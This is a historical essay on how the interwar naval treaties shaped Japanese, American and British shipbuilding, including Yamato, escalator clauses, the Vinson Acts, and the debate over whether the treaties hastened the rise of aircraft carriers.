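The 1930 treaty exempted support ships from its limits only if they could make no more than 20 knots, carried no torpedoes or armour, and had no equipment for landing aircraft, according to the text on NavWeaps. It did not prevent a navy from designing such a ship so that a dockyard could later give it more powerful engines and a flight deck.

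Japan built five ships on this principle, all with long, strong hulls of roughly 10,000 tons. Three were submarine tenders, which carried fuel, torpedoes and spare parts for submarines. The other two, *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*, were seaplane tenders. Japan finished them in 1938, when no limits applied, and gave them a speed of about 29 knots and room for some 24 seaplanes.

Passenger liners were the other source of hulls. The Washington treaty prohibited preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Japan began building its convertible liners between 1938 and 1940, after the ban lapsed. The government paid 60 per cent of the cost of the two largest, *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. In return, the shipping company accepted a double hull, more space between decks, extra fuel capacity, and a layout that left room for hangars,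 lifts and aviation fuel tanks.

The dates and aircraft numbers in the table are approximate.

| Carrier | Original role | Conversion | Time taken | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zuihō* | Submarine tender *Takasaki*, unfinished | 1940 | 12 months | 30 |
| *Shōhō* | Submarine tender *Tsurugisaki* | Late 1940 to winter 1941–42 | 12 to 14 months | 30 |
| *Ryūhō* | Submarine tender *Taigei* | December 1941 to November 1942 | 11 months | 31 |
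| *Chitose*, *Chiyoda* | Seaplane tenders | 1943 | 10 to 11 months each | 30 each |
| *Taiyō* | Liner *Kasuga Maru*, unfinished | May to September 1941 | 4 months | 27 |
| *Jun'yō* | Liner *Kashiwara Maru*, unfinished | February 1941 to May 1942 | 15 months | 50 |
| *Hiyō* | Liner *Izumo Maru*, unfinished | February 1941 to July 1942 | 17 months | 50 |

The Japanese navy had reportedly hoped to convert a tender in about three months. The work took a year, partly because yards replaced the submarine tenders' unreliable diesel engines with steam turbines. That was still much less than the three years and eight months Japan needed to build the large carrier *Shōkaku*. But the converted tenders carried fewer than half as many aircraft as *Shōkaku*, and the converted liners could make only about 25 knots.

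Peacetime preparation may have saved Japan less time than it expected. In 1942 the United States converted four 18-knot naval oilers into small carriers in about six months each. It had subsidised those ships as fast tankers, not as future carriers.

The 1930 treaty also let Japan keep the old battle cruiser *Hiei* as a training ship if it removed her side armour, some of her guns, and enough boilers to limit her to 18 knots. Japan did this but began rebuilding her late in 1936, and by 1940 she was a fast battleship again. Britain and the United States each kept one battleship on the same terms, *Iron Duke* and *Wyoming*, and never restored them. Japan's plan to give the *Mogami* cruisers 8-inch guns was similar to the rebuilding of *Hiei*, but on a smaller scale.

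### *Yamato*

In October 1934, two months before Saito's assurance about naval expansion, Japan's Naval General Staff requested designs for a new battleship with guns of more than 18 inches. The designers drew about two dozen versions before the navy settled on *Yamato*. She had nine 18.1-inch guns, a speed of 27 knots and a standard displacement of about 63,000 tons, 80 per cent more than the old treaty maximum.

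Japan could not outbuild the United States, so it wanted ships that were individually superior. Japanese planners expected the Panama Canal to limit the size of American battleships. Its locks were 110 feet wide, and the US Navy wanted all its battleships to fit through so that it could move them between the Atlantic and the Pacific. *Yamato* was about 127 feet wide. The planners thought that a ship narrow enough for the locks could not carry comparable guns and armour, and that the Americans would need years to respond with a wider one.

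On paper, *Yamato* had a modest advantage over American battleships. Her guns fired shells of about 3,200 pounds, or roughly 29,000 pounds in a full salvo. Nine American 16-inch guns with the heavy shell introduced around 1940 fired about 24,300 pounds. *Yamato* fired about 19 per cent more weight and outranged the American ships, but she weighed 40 per cent more than the largest of them. The Panama Canal was also a less permanent obstacle than Japanese planners assumed. In 1940 the US Navy ordered five battleships too wide for the existing locks, and the government had begun planning larger locks. It later cancelled both.

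A naval yard began *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937, and a private yard began her sister *Musashi* at Nagasaki the next March. The builders hung screens around the hulls, and the screens at Nagasaki used so much rope that fishermen ran short of it. The Japanese navy described the guns as 16-inch weapons even in its own documents. It hid part of the cost by asking parliament for destroyers and a submarine that it did not intend to build.

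This secrecy hid the ships' exact size, but foreign governments still suspected that they would be very large. Eleven months before *Yamato*'s keel was laid, Grew (1936) reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that naval attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible. The British ambassador had also told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. According to *Time*, reports of 46,000-ton ships worried foreign governments early in 1938. Both tonnages were too low, but they showed that Japan was no longer building to 35,000 tons.

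### The escalator clauses

The treaties included provisions in case some country built beyond the limits. In 1936 Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 treaty, which covered construction by outside powers, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The second London treaty of March 1936, which Britain, the United States and France signed without Japan, did not include any ratios or total limits. It restricted the size and guns of each new ship. The official print, the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), gives these maximums:

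- Battleships: 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns.
- Aircraft carriers: 23,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns.
- Light cruisers: 8,000 tons.
- Submarines: 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns.

The 1936 London treaty also banned new heavy cruisers and any new battleship of less than 17,500 tons until 1943. This left a gap in size between cruisers and battleships, so that nobody could start another race in ships just larger than a cruiser. Each party had to give the others details of a new ship, including her speed, engine power and guns, at least four months before laying the keel.

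The signatories could escape these limits in several ways. Article 4 would raise the maximum gun calibre from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Article 6 let a signatory return to 10,000-ton cruisers if foreign cruiser construction threatened its security. Article 25 let a signatory depart from the limits if an outside country authorised, built or bought a battleship, carrier or submarine that broke them. The signatory had to announce its plans and consult the others, and could go ahead after three months.

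The 14-inch gun limit lasted only until Japan rejected it. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to urge Tokyo to accept the limit and to warn that triggering an escalator clause might "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". The list of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial on Cultural Japan dates Japan's refusal to 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline.

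Article 25 was harder to use because it required an actual ship. On 5 February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan what it was building. Japan declined to say a week later, arguing in a reply quoted by ibiblio that exchanging information would not contribute to fair disarmament without limits on fleet size. Naval circles in Tokyo were blunter, describing secrecy as indispensable to a country with a weaker navy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

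The refusal put the Americans in an awkward legal position. On 8 March, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, although *Yamato* had been under construction for four months. Hull argued that Japan's silence was a threat to American security, and by the end of March Britain and the United States had decided to treat it as sufficient grounds for exceeding the 35,000-ton limit. France said it would stay within the limit unless another European power exceeded it.

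The consultations took the full three months. On 30 June 1938, nearly eight months after *Yamato*'s keel was laid, the three governments signed a protocol that raised the maximum for battleships to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would not go above 40,000 tons for the present, according to Hansard (1938). The clause worked only because the signatories were willing to act without the evidence it seemed to require.

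### Two answers to the 14-inch limit

The clause on gun size caused particular trouble because designers had to begin work before they knew which guns the treaty would allow. The American and British navies dealt with this differently.

The United States planned the *North Carolina* class with twelve 14-inch guns in three turrets of four. The designers made sure a turret with three 16-inch guns would fit in the same space at about the same weight. After Japan's refusal, President Roosevelt hesitated and appealed to Tokyo once more. The navy chose the larger guns in July 1937, and construction of the first ship began in October. With the heavy shell introduced later, the nine 16-inch guns fired 24,300 pounds in a salvo, 35 per cent more than the about 18,000 pounds that twelve 14-inch guns would have fired.

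The designers had kept open the choice between 14-inch and 16-inch guns, but they had planned *North Carolina*'s armour to resist only 14-inch shells. They could not thicken it enough to resist 16-inch shells without starting the design again, so the ship carried guns that could penetrate her own armour. The next class, *South Dakota*, was armoured against 16-inch shells.

Britain felt it could not wait for the treaties to end. Germany and Italy were already building modern battleships, and in January 1936 the Admiralty approved a schedule of ten new ships, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. Heavy turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty had to order them about a year before the April 1937 deadline. It expected the 14-inch gun limit to become law and chose that size for *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, which it began on 1 January 1937. It used the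 same guns on three more ships begun that summer because new turrets would have delayed them.

The five ships each carried ten 14-inch guns, which fired a salvo of about 15,900 pounds, a third less than *North Carolina*'s. Their complicated four-gun turrets also broke down in action. Civilian workmen were still aboard *Prince of Wales* trying to fix hers when she fought the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941.

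But Britain needed the ships sooner than the United States did. *King George V* entered service about four months before *North Carolina*, and fixing severe vibration in *North Carolina*'s propeller shafts then took much of 1941. If the Admiralty had waited a year for larger guns, neither of its new battleships would have been available to fight *Bismarck*. The American solution produced a better ship, and it suited a country that was not at war until December 1941.

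### The Anglo-German agreement

The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to six small battleships and banned it from having submarines. In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military restrictions, and on 18 June Britain signed the naval agreement that let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage in each class of ship. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, which Germany could raise to 100 per cent after giving notice.

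British officials reasoned that Germany would rebuild its fleet anyway, and that limiting it to a fixed fraction of Britain's was better than another naval race like the one before 1914. With the limit at 35 per cent, Britain could still send a strong fleet to the Far East and keep enough ships at home. The officials had some reason to hurry. Naval Gazing notes that Germany had already begun the battleship *Gneisenau* when the two governments signed.

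The agreement did less to restrain Germany than these officials hoped, because its tonnage limit was higher than German yards could reach for years. When war began in September 1939, Germany's finished capital ships totaled 82,000 tons by its own declared figures, less than half its allowance of about 184,000. The agreement had also given France a reason to exceed its own battleship allowance.

The agreement did bring Germany into the system of limits on individual ships. In July 1937 Germany accepted rules like those of the 1936 treaty. The UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938) records that Germany signed a matching protocol on the same day as the 45,000-ton agreement. Germany was already building *Bismarck* well over her declared 35,000 tons. Hitler cancelled the 1935 agreement in April 1939.

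### American laws and British factories

The United States had not built up to its treaty limits, so it could expand its fleet considerably without leaving any treaty. In 1933 Roosevelt put $238 million of public works money into warships, partly to create jobs. Carl Vinson, a Georgia congressman who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, then wrote a series of laws authorising more ships.

| Act | Date | What it authorised |
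|---|---|---|
| Vinson-Trammell Act | March 1934 | Building the fleet up to its treaty limits, about 100 ships over eight years |
| Second Vinson Act | May 1938 | About 20 per cent more tonnage |
| Third Vinson Act | June 1940 | A further 11 per cent, or 167,000 tons |
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | July 1940 | A further 70 per cent, or 1,325,000 tons |

The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 made the treaty limits a target for the size of the fleet, though Congress still had to vote the money for each year's ships. Until then, opponents of spending could point out that nothing obliged the country to build up to those limits. The act also gave shipyards and steel firms a reason to expect steady orders.

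The Two-Ocean Navy Act alone authorized more tonnage than the entire Japanese navy had in 1941. It provided for 385,000 tons of battleships and 200,000 tons of aircraft carriers.

By 1936 the British government was ready to pay for battleships, but much of the industry that made them had disappeared. Britain had ordered only two battleships since 1922, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Beardmore's shipyard on the Clyde closed, and Armstrong, a leading naval builder before 1914, merged with its rival Vickers. By the mid-1930s three firms still made heavy armour, and only Vickers-Armstrongs could design and build large gun turrets. In 1938 the Admiralty had to order about 12,000 tons of armour from Czechoslovakia.

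The treaties were only partly responsible for these closures. Merchant shipbuilding collapsed in the slump after 1929, and British governments would have cut naval orders in the 1920s without any treaty. But armour and heavy turrets had few civilian uses, so turret factories depended on battleships, while shipyards could survive the battleship holiday by building liners and cargo ships.

The shortage limited what Britain could build for years. Britain began two *Lion*-class battleships with 16-inch guns in 1939, suspended them when war broke out and never finished them. Designers planned its last battleship, *Vanguard*, around four spare 15-inch turrets because new ones would have taken too long. Dockyards had removed those turrets from *Courageous* and *Glorious* when they converted the two ships to carriers in the 1920s. Even so, *Vanguard* was not ready until 1946.

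American industry had also lost capacity. The Cramp shipyard in Philadelphia closed in 1927, and the navy had shut its own armour plant in West Virginia. Both reopened when rearmament began. The United States had more steelworks, engineering firms and skilled workers to draw on, and two more years of peace in which to use them.

### Who gained from breakout

The table counts the battleships and large carriers that each navy began building between January 1937 and December 1941. It leaves out Japan's converted tenders and liners. Tonnages are approximate standard displacements as designed.

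| Navy | Battleships begun | Finished by August 1945 | Large carriers begun | Finished by August 1945 | Total tons begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 545,000 |
| Britain | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 440,000 |
| Japan | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 330,000 |

In five years without limits, Japan began about 61 per cent as much tonnage as the United States, almost exactly the treaty ratio it had rejected. It began only seven ships to the Americans' sixteen because each *Yamato* used so much steel. Japan finished the third ship of that class as a carrier, *Shinano*, and abandoned the fourth. An American submarine sank *Shinano* in November 1944, ten days after she entered service.

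The other powers gained little. France began a battleship and a carrier in these years but finished neither. Italy completed one of its two battleships, and Germany abandoned the two it started in 1939.

Japan gained a temporary advantage. Its large carriers *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku* joined the fleet in August and September 1941, while the first American carriers of the new *Essex* class were still under construction. Japanese planners estimated that their navy would have about 70 per cent of American strength at the end of 1941, the figure they had wanted since before the Washington conference. They expected it to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Besides the ships in the table, the Americans had ordered seven more battleships and eight more large carriers by the end of 1941. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan timed its attack to use its advantage before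 it disappeared, and the estimates support their argument. The American oil embargo of August 1941 also pressed Japan to act soon, since its fleet could not wait long without fuel.

Japan's departure from the treaties caused only part of the American expansion. Congress passed the 1938 act during Japan's war in China and after Japan had refused to disclose its building plans, so Japanese policy clearly contributed to it. But Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act less than a month after France surrendered to Germany, when Americans feared that Britain and its fleet might be next. Even if Japan had still been bound by the ratio, the United States would probably have adopted much the same programme in 1940, because it would have had strong reasons to leave the treaties itself.

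## Would aircraft carriers have displaced battleships without the treaties?

In 1922 every major navy measured its strength in battleships. By 1944 the Americans had organised their Pacific fleet around aircraft carriers. The naval treaties came in between, and the case for crediting them with the change is that the battleship holiday freed money and half-built hulls, and that the hulls gave the American and Japanese navies large carriers years early. Officers then used those carriers to work out how to fight with aircraft, and their methods shaped the fleets that went to war in 1941.

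Carriers would very likely have displaced battleships even without the treaties, because aircraft were improving for reasons that had little to do with naval limits. The Washington treaty did, however, give the US Navy two large carriers that Congress would probably not have paid for in the 1920s.

Historians disagree about how the treaties affected the US Navy. Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the navy in the Second World War, thought the navy would have been better prepared if the country had never signed a naval treaty. Roger Dingman, a historian of the Washington conference, describes this view in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. John Kuehn argues against it in an interview with the institute, saying that the navy's innovations between the wars happened "within and in part because of the constraints" of the Washington treaty.

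Kuehn's case is stronger for bases and logistics than for carriers. His main example from naval aviation is the flight-deck cruiser, which the navy never built. He later told Nelson in an interview that his book covered innovation episodically rather than comprehensively. A few well-chosen programmes can show that the treaties prompted some new ideas, but not that they helped naval aviation overall.

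### Carriers before the treaties

Navies had launched air attacks from the sea for years before the Washington conference. Kowner's *Passing the Baton* dates the first such attack to 5 September 1914, when seaplanes from a Japanese ship bombed the German base at Qingdao in China. In July 1918 seven fighters took off from the British *Furious* and destroyed two airships in their shed at Tondern, then in northern Germany. Two months later Britain completed *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck.

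By the time Hughes made his proposal in November 1921, three navies had decided that they wanted carriers. Britain was working on *Eagle* and *Hermes* and rebuilding *Furious*, the Americans were converting *Langley*, and Japan launched *Hōshō* the day after his speech.

Some senior officers already doubted the battleship. Admiral William Sims, president of the US Naval War College, had thought little of carriers during the First World War, but he changed his mind after watching war games at the college. He said that if he had his way he "would arrest the building of great battleships" and spend the money on newer weapons, according to *Carrier Evolution V*.

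Rivalry with the army also pushed the US Navy towards aviation. In July 1921 Brigadier General Billy Mitchell's army bombers sank the captured German battleship *Ostfriesland* in a test off Virginia. Mitchell wanted a single air force to control all military aircraft. Congress created the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics that summer, partly to keep naval aircraft from coming under his control.

This early activity shows that carrier aviation began before the treaties, but not how fast it would have developed without them, since in 1921 no navy had a carrier that was both large and fast, and Congress had refused to fund one.

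### Did the treaties free money and hulls?

A navy with a fixed budget that stops building battleships can spend the money on carriers instead. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1928) wrote that a navy that wanted more aeroplanes and aviators had to be prepared to get along with fewer guns and turret officers. Pearlman, reviewing Kuehn's U.S. Naval Institute book, argues that the freeze on battleships did lead the navy to put more time, money and imagination into carriers and submarines.

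The American naval budget was not fixed, and most of the money the treaty saved went to taxpayers. In *Navy Force Planning and Design* (2025), Curzon, Perinovic and colleagues count one aircraft carrier, 16 cruisers, 11 destroyers and six submarines that the navy began or received money for between 1922 and 1932. They conclude that politicians' reluctance to build up to the treaty limits constrained the navy, rather than the limits themselves. If the treaty had released a large sum for carriers, the navy should have been able to start more than one, *Ranger*, in those ten years.

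Pearlman's argument about time and imagination has better support. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the navy's professional head, recommended ways to make up for the bases that the treaty had ruled out. According to Dingman, his list included more emphasis on carrier aviation, along with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines and 10,000-ton cruisers. This is direct evidence that the treaty influenced what American admirals asked for. President Coolidge told them to put the items in order of priority and cut their budget.

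The treaty's effect on the hulls is much clearer. Without it, the navy could have finished its incomplete battle cruisers as designed, scrapped them or converted them to carriers. It would have had good reason to finish at least some of them, because Britain and Japan both had battle cruisers in service and the United States had none. Each hull it converted would have meant one fewer fast, heavily armed ship of a kind its rivals already had. The treaty removed this tradeoff by forbidding the United States to finish any of the six as battle cruisers.

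Tight budgets might have stopped the battle cruisers even without the treaties. Congress was already turning against naval spending before the conference, and Japan could not afford its own programme for long. But budget cuts alone would not have produced carriers. After cancelling the battle cruisers, Congress would have had to pay about $22 million each, by the estimates of the time, to convert two of them into carriers. The treaty made that easier by setting a carrier allowance that the navy could ask Congress to fill.

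Friedman says that converting *Lexington* and *Saratoga* made American naval aviation grow much faster than anyone could have expected. The two ships were far larger than anything Congress had been willing to buy. Friedman says they were also far larger than anything the navy had envisaged, but that is hard to reconcile with the 39,000-ton carriers its designers had drawn in 1921.

### Ships, war games and careers

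It is less clear how much of the navy's new way of fighting came from having these large ships. Reeves worked out his deck-parking methods on *Langley*, which was not a product of the treaty, and Nimitz also used her to try the circular formation. Friedman ranks both among the most important American tactical developments of the period and traces them to games that students played before the large carriers were ready.

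The games did not depend on the number of real carriers either. Players often had more carriers than the treaty permitted, because the rules assumed that the navy would convert fast liners in wartime.

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* added large-scale proof of what carriers could do. The slow *Langley* could launch about 35 planes, while *Saratoga* sent twice as many against the Panama Canal after a high-speed run. Friedman thinks the potential of naval aviation would have remained far more theoretical without the two ships. This seems right, because an officer who distrusted the games could dismiss an imaginary carrier much more easily than one that had just surprised his fleet.

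*American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999), by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles, attributes American success to the way the Naval War College, the fleet and the Bureau of Aeronautics corrected one another. The college suggested what a mass of aircraft might do, the fleet tried it at sea, and the bureau used the results when ordering better planes. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* lists the innovations the book covers as special carrier aircraft, radar, logistics and war games. By the book's account, the treaty carriers were valuable because the navy had a system for learning from them. All three organisations existed before the Washington treaty.

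The political scientist Stephen Rosen puts more weight on promotion, arguing that a peacetime military adopts a new way of fighting only when officers who practise it can reach senior rank. *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2014) summarises his theory as three struggles, intellectual, political and technological, and describes his example, Rear Admiral Moffett. Moffett had commanded a battleship, so he had standing with traditional officers when he argued that aviators deserved careers of their own. The 1926 law gave aviators and observers a route to senior rank by reserving carrier commands for them.

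The treaty carriers probably helped here, though Rosen's theory does not require them. A navy whose only carrier was a converted collier could offer its aviators just one modest command. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were among the largest warships in the world, with crews of about 2,000, and ambitious captains wanted to command them.

The Battle of Midway does not fit Rosen's explanation neatly, because neither Rear Admiral Frank Jack Fletcher nor Rear Admiral Raymond Spruance, who commanded the American carriers there, was an aviator. Friedman credits the Newport games with teaching such officers how to use aircraft. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since Fletcher and Spruance relied on aviators who had spent fifteen years or more building careers in carriers.

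### Why Britain fell behind

The treaty's five signatories used their carrier allowances very differently. The table shows their position at the end of 1936, using declared tonnages and approximate aircraft capacity. It includes *Akagi*, which was in a dockyard, and leaves out *Langley*, which was losing part of her flight deck.

| Navy | Carriers, tons | Share of allowance used | Aircraft capacity | Aircraft per 1,000 tons | Who controlled naval aircraft |
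|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,500 | 60% | 230 | 2.9 | Navy |
| Britain | 115,400 | 85% | 190 | 1.6 | Mostly the air force |
| Japan | 68,400 | 84% | 200 | 2.9 | Navy |
| France | 22,100 | 37% | 40 | 1.8 | Navy and air ministry |
| Italy | 0 | 0% | 0 | n/a | Air force |

Britain had about 43 per cent more carrier tonnage than the United States but room for almost a fifth fewer aircraft. Large hulls were not enough to produce a strong carrier force; otherwise, Britain should have had the strongest. Japan's ratio of aircraft to tonnage looks better than it was because its ships weighed more than it declared.

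Many historians blame the Royal Air Force for Britain's lag in carrier aviation. On 1 April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service, with about 55,000 officers and men, into the new air force. The navy lost most of its experienced airmen, so few British admirals of the 1930s had been pilots. From 1924 many of the pilots on the navy's ships came from the navy and held ranks in both services, but the air force still trained them and ordered their planes. The government decided in 1937 to return carrier aviation to the navy and completed the transfer in May 1939.

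The effects were visible in the aircraft. When war began, Britain's standard torpedo bomber was the Fairey Swordfish, a biplane that entered service in 1936 and could reach about 120 knots. Japan's equivalent, the Nakajima B5N, entered service soon afterwards and could reach nearly 200. Because Britain's air force was worried about German bombers, it had little reason to devote scarce design effort to naval planes.

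The Admiralty shared responsibility with the air force. It asked for aircraft that could scout, spot for the guns and drop torpedoes, which made it hard to build a fast one. It also chose to keep planes in hangars rather than on deck. Friedman says the British accepted small air groups because, until well into the war, they saw carriers mainly as support for the battle fleet. Dingman argues that the treaty made this conservatism worse by prolonging British superiority in battleships. That is plausible, but he draws largely on Kuehn's book for this part of his essay, so the two are not independent sources.

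Money also limited carrier building. Britain could have replaced about 70,000 tons of its carriers at any time because they counted as experimental, but it started only one replacement, *Ark Royal*, in 1935. She entered service in 1938 with room for about 60 aircraft.

Britain had lost its lead in numbers and equipment, but it still understood what carrier aircraft could do. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 Swordfish from the new carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put three battleships out of action for the loss of two planes. The following May, a torpedo from one of *Ark Royal*'s Swordfish jammed *Bismarck*'s rudder, which allowed British battleships to catch her.

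### France and Italy

France completed only one carrier between the wars, *Béarn*, which was too slow to work with a modern fleet. An air ministry created in 1928 took over part of naval aviation for several years, and the navy spent most of its money on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It began building a proper carrier, *Joffre*, in November 1938 but abandoned construction when Germany defeated France in 1940.

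Italy built no carriers because Mussolini and most of his naval advisers thought it did not need them. The country reaches into the middle of the Mediterranean, so planes from Sicily and the mainland could cover much of the sea where its fleet expected to fight. An independent air force had also controlled all military aircraft since 1923 and did not want to share them.

This reasoning was weak because the planes had to reach the right ships in time. At the battle off Calabria in July 1940, Italian bombers arrived after the main action and attacked some of their own ships by mistake. At Cape Matapan, eight months later, a plane from the British carrier *Formidable* stopped the cruiser *Pola* with a torpedo, and the Italians lost two more *Zara*-class cruisers that went back to help her. Italy then began converting a liner into the carrier *Aquila*, but had not finished when it surrendered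 in September 1943.

The comparison supports the view that control of aircraft mattered, since both navies that ran their own air arms had strong carrier forces by 1941. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* makes a similar but more general argument that technology creates possibilities and an institution has to learn how to use them.

However, the American and Japanese navies also expected to fight each other across an ocean with few airfields, so they needed carriers more than France or Italy did. Five navies are too few to separate the effect of geography from that of organisation. The navies also influenced one another. Friedman reports that Japanese officers said after the war that they had followed the US Navy step by step, so anything the treaty did for American carriers may have affected Japan's.

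Comparing the five signatories also cannot isolate the treaty's effect, because it applied to all of them and no similar navy existed outside it. Germany began a carrier, *Graf Zeppelin*, in December 1936 and never finished her, but until 1935 the Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having military aircraft. The Soviet Union, which had signed neither naval treaty, began four huge battleships and no carriers between 1938 and 1940. But it had little experience of building large warships, so its choices are weak evidence of what Britain or the United States would have done.

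### Did the cap hold carriers back?

Friedman thinks the conversions helped American aviation but the treaty's carrier cap later hurt it. He points out that the US Navy had only seven fleet carriers just before the Pacific war, while Japan had ten, and blames "the dead hand" of the Washington treaty. When the United States rearmed in the 1930s, it built towards tonnages that delegates had chosen in 1922, when carriers were barely out of the experimental stage.

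Counting all ten of Japan's carriers in December 1941 overstates the gap, because only six were large and fast. The other four, including *Hōshō*, were small, slow or both.

The cap was also generous by the standards of 1922. Friedman attributes the high figure to the British, who had used carriers in the war, and says the US Navy would have been satisfied with much less. Hughes had proposed only 80,000 tons for the United States, of which *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have used all but 14,000.

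American shipbuilding after the limits ended is better evidence. Between January 1937 and the end of September 1939, the navy had no treaty limit on its total carrier tonnage, but it laid down four battleships and only one carrier, *Hornet*, begun in the last week of that period. If the cap had been holding back a strong demand for carriers, more should have followed.

Friedman's point is stronger if the cap acted as a target rather than a barrier. After the 1934 Vinson-Trammell Act, Congress could use the treaty cap set in 1922 to decide how many carriers the navy needed. But the act also got *Wasp* built at a time when Congress had shown little interest in buying carriers for their own sake.

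Japan is a better example of a navy that wanted more than it was allowed, as *Ryūjō* and the convertible tenders show. Japan laid down the much larger *Shōkaku* in December 1937, less than a year after the limits expired. The cap probably kept Japan from building at least one large carrier in the mid-1930s.

### What navies expected in 1941

Even the navies with the best carriers did not plan to replace their battleships with carriers. An American ten-year programme based on the laws of 1934 and 1938 provided for 14 new battleships and five carriers. In December 1938 the General Board concluded that fighting Germany, Italy and Japan at once would require 40 battleships and 18 carriers, according to Curzon and colleagues.

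By then every major navy had gone back to ordering battleships, which suggests that fifteen years of restrictions had not persuaded admirals to give them up. The admirals were not necessarily wrong, since no aircraft had yet sunk a modern battleship at sea, planes could do little at night or in bad weather, and a navy without new battleships would have had trouble against *Bismarck*. Friedman says that by the 1930s the General Board was asking when, not whether, carriers would supersede battleships.

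The war changed these priorities quickly. Between the attack on Pearl Harbor and August 1945, the US Navy commissioned eight battleships, 17 *Essex*-class carriers and nine smaller carriers built on cruiser hulls. That was more than three carriers for every battleship, whereas the navy had planned for nearly three battleships per carrier. Curzon and colleagues attribute the carrier's rise mainly to wartime needs and to the efforts of Admiral Ernest King, the navy's wartime commander.

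The Americans did not simply replace the battleships they lost at Pearl Harbor with carriers, according to Hone (2013) in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*. Hone calls that account a myth because the doctrine of 1941 did not allow for such a substitution. The navy had learned before the war how to launch a strike from one carrier, but it still had to learn how to keep several together for weeks, protect them with radar and fighters, and supply them at sea. At the end of 1942, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) recalled that all the world's navies had begun the war "thinking in terms of Jutland".

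Japanese decisions also sped up the shift from battleships to carriers. The Pearl Harbor attack disabled most of the American battle line, and Japan then held back its newest battleships until 1944 for a decisive battle. Friedman argues that neither was inevitable, and that without them the Pacific campaign might not have been a carrier war so early.

### The treaty-era ships at war

Most of the carriers that fought in the first six months of the Pacific war were begun or converted under the treaty limits. An asterisk marks those begun, or converted into carriers, after the limits expired.

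| Battle | American carriers | Japanese carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | None in harbour | *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Sōryū*, *Hiryū*, *Shōkaku*\*, *Zuikaku*\* |
| Coral Sea, May 1942 | *Lexington* (lost), *Yorktown* (damaged) | *Shōkaku*\* (damaged), *Zuikaku*\*, *Shōhō*\* (lost) |
| Midway, June 1942 | *Yorktown* (lost), *Enterprise*, *Hornet*\* | *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Sōryū*, *Hiryū* (all lost) |

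Six of the seven carriers in the main action at Midway dated from the treaty years, and the seventh, *Hornet*, was nearly a copy of *Yorktown*. The treaties therefore strongly influenced which ships fought the battles that established the carrier's reputation.

The battles also exposed how vulnerable carriers were. *Lexington* survived bomb and torpedo hits in the Coral Sea, but petrol vapour from her cracked fuel tanks later exploded and set her on fire. *Zuikaku* was undamaged but lost so many planes and crews that she missed Midway. Workers at Pearl Harbor patched up *Yorktown* in three days, in time for her to reach Midway.

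Wildenberg's *Midway* (2005) attributes the American victory to better doctrine once the two sides were engaged. Luck mattered too, since dive bombers from *Enterprise* and *Yorktown* happened to arrive at almost the same moment, while the Japanese fighters were busy with torpedo planes. But the US Navy had practised dive bombing for more than a decade, much of it from *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

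The treaty cruisers had a harder time in the night battles off Guadalcanal. Three carriers and most of the heavy cruisers then available in the Pacific supported the American landing there on 7 August 1942, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review. The carriers withdrew on the evening of the 8th. A few hours later, five Japanese heavy cruisers and three smaller ships surprised the Allied warships near Savo Island. The Allies lost more than 1,000 men and four treaty cruisers: the Australian *Canberra* and the American *Astoria*, *Quincy* and *Vincennes*. The Japanese lost no ships in the battle. Scout planes aboard the American cruisers had caught fire and lit up the ships as targets.

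The Americans did better at Cape Esperance in October, where they sank a heavy cruiser and a destroyer and lost one destroyer. Two of their ships, *Boise* and *Helena*, were large light cruisers of the type the London treaty had encouraged, and the close fight in the dark suited their quick-firing guns. *Northampton*, sunk by Japanese torpedoes at Tassafaronga at the end of November, was the fifth Allied treaty cruiser lost in these night battles.

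Battleships also fought near Guadalcanal. In the early hours of 13 November, the treaty cruiser *San Francisco* crippled *Hiei*, a battleship that Japan had once disarmed for use as a training ship, and aircraft finished her off after daybreak. Two nights later, the new American battleship *Washington* sank *Kirishima* with radar-aimed 16-inch guns. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) questions the usual account, in which Pearl Harbor and the sinking of two British battleships off Malaya in December 1941 showed that carriers had displaced battleships. Guadalcanal gives some reason to doubt that account, because carriers could dominate the sea for hundreds of miles by day, but in 1942 each side still needed gun-armed ships to control the same water at night.

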